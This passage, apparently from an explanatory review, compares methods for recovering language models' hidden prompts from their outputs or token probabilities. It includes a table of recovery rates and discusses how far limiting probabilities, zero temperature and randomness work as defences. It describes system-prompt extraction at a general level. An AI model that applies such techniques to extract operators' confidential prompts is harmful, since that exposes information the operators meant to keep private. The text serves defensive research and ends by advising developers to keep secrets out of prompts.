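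Because the inverse model can produce several candidates, the searcher can send each one to the target and check whether the response is similar to the original. For a question about finding out competitors' pricing strategies, one of seven candidates was the exact prompt and the others were mostly related questions. The inverse model did badly on a question about whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors, producing instead a question about "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier".

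Exact recovery also requires the target's tokeniser, which some closed services don't publish. The score fell sharply when the responses came from Llama-2, which uses a different vocabulary, though the recovered prompts often kept the general meaning.

### Comparing the recovery scores

| Method | Access to the target | Training prompts | Evidence for each hidden prompt | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
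| Morris and colleagues | Token probabilities | 2.33 million | All probabilities at one step | 27% base, 23% chat |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text | 30,000 | 64 responses | 41% base, 21% chat |
| Nazir and colleagues | Token probabilities | About 2 million | About 4,200 probabilities at each of 32 steps (base) or 64 (chat) | 51% base, 51% chat |
| Ye and colleagues | Text and weights | 15,000 from each of eight collections | One response | 10% chat |
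| Suhail and colleagues | Text | 400, plus text from the target | One response | Not comparable |

The scores in the top three rows are the easiest to compare, since they come from the same collection of prompts and the same Llama-2 models. Differences of a few points still mean little, because scores for the same method vary between papers. On Llama-2 Chat, the method of Morris and colleagues recovered 23.4% of prompts in its original paper and 26.6% in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Nazir and colleagues list 17.0% for the standard version and 23.4% for one adapted to that model.

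The test set and the number of responses matter far more. Ye and colleagues tested the same method with different prompts and less training data, and it recovered 0.05%. Output2prompt fell from 21.1% to 4.0% when it had to recover different prompts from one response instead of 64.

Suhail and colleagues report that PTP scores 64.8 for exact match and 63.6 for token F1, both out of 100. A prompt that matches exactly has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 can't be lower than the percentage of exact matches. The exact match figure must therefore measure something else or contain an error. In their comparison, PTP did better than output2prompt on BLEU, while output2prompt did slightly better on text embedding similarity.

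### What restricting token probabilities prevents

A service can make exact recovery harder by revealing fewer probabilities. Morris and colleagues found that their inverse model did poorly unless it received nearly the whole distribution, so it would recover little from a list of the five most likely tokens. But hiding probabilities isn't enough if users can work them out by biasing individual tokens. Nazir and colleagues note that removing the bias option blocks their attack but also takes away a feature that some customers use.

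Text responses still contain information about the prompt. In principle, someone could estimate the token probabilities by sampling many times, but unlikely tokens almost never appear, and their probabilities hold much of the information about the prompt's exact wording. This may help explain why the probability-based model from Nazir and colleagues recovered 60.5% of programming prompts exactly from Llama-2 Chat, while output2prompt recovered 16.9%. The probability-based model also had far more training data, so access to probabilities may account for only part of the gap.

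Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its likeliest token. Later work suggests that this isn't foolproof. Repeating a question at zero temperature gives a user no new information, but they can ask different questions under the same system prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did. Making the responses more random doesn't help much either. When Ye and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0, their exact recovery rate fell only from 6.9% to 4.6%.

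An attacker may not need an inverse model. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, 2026) used only text queries to get more than 80% of 1,200 commercial applications to reveal their system prompts. Zhang and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a prompt staying secret, and to keep confidential information out of any prompt whose outputs are public.
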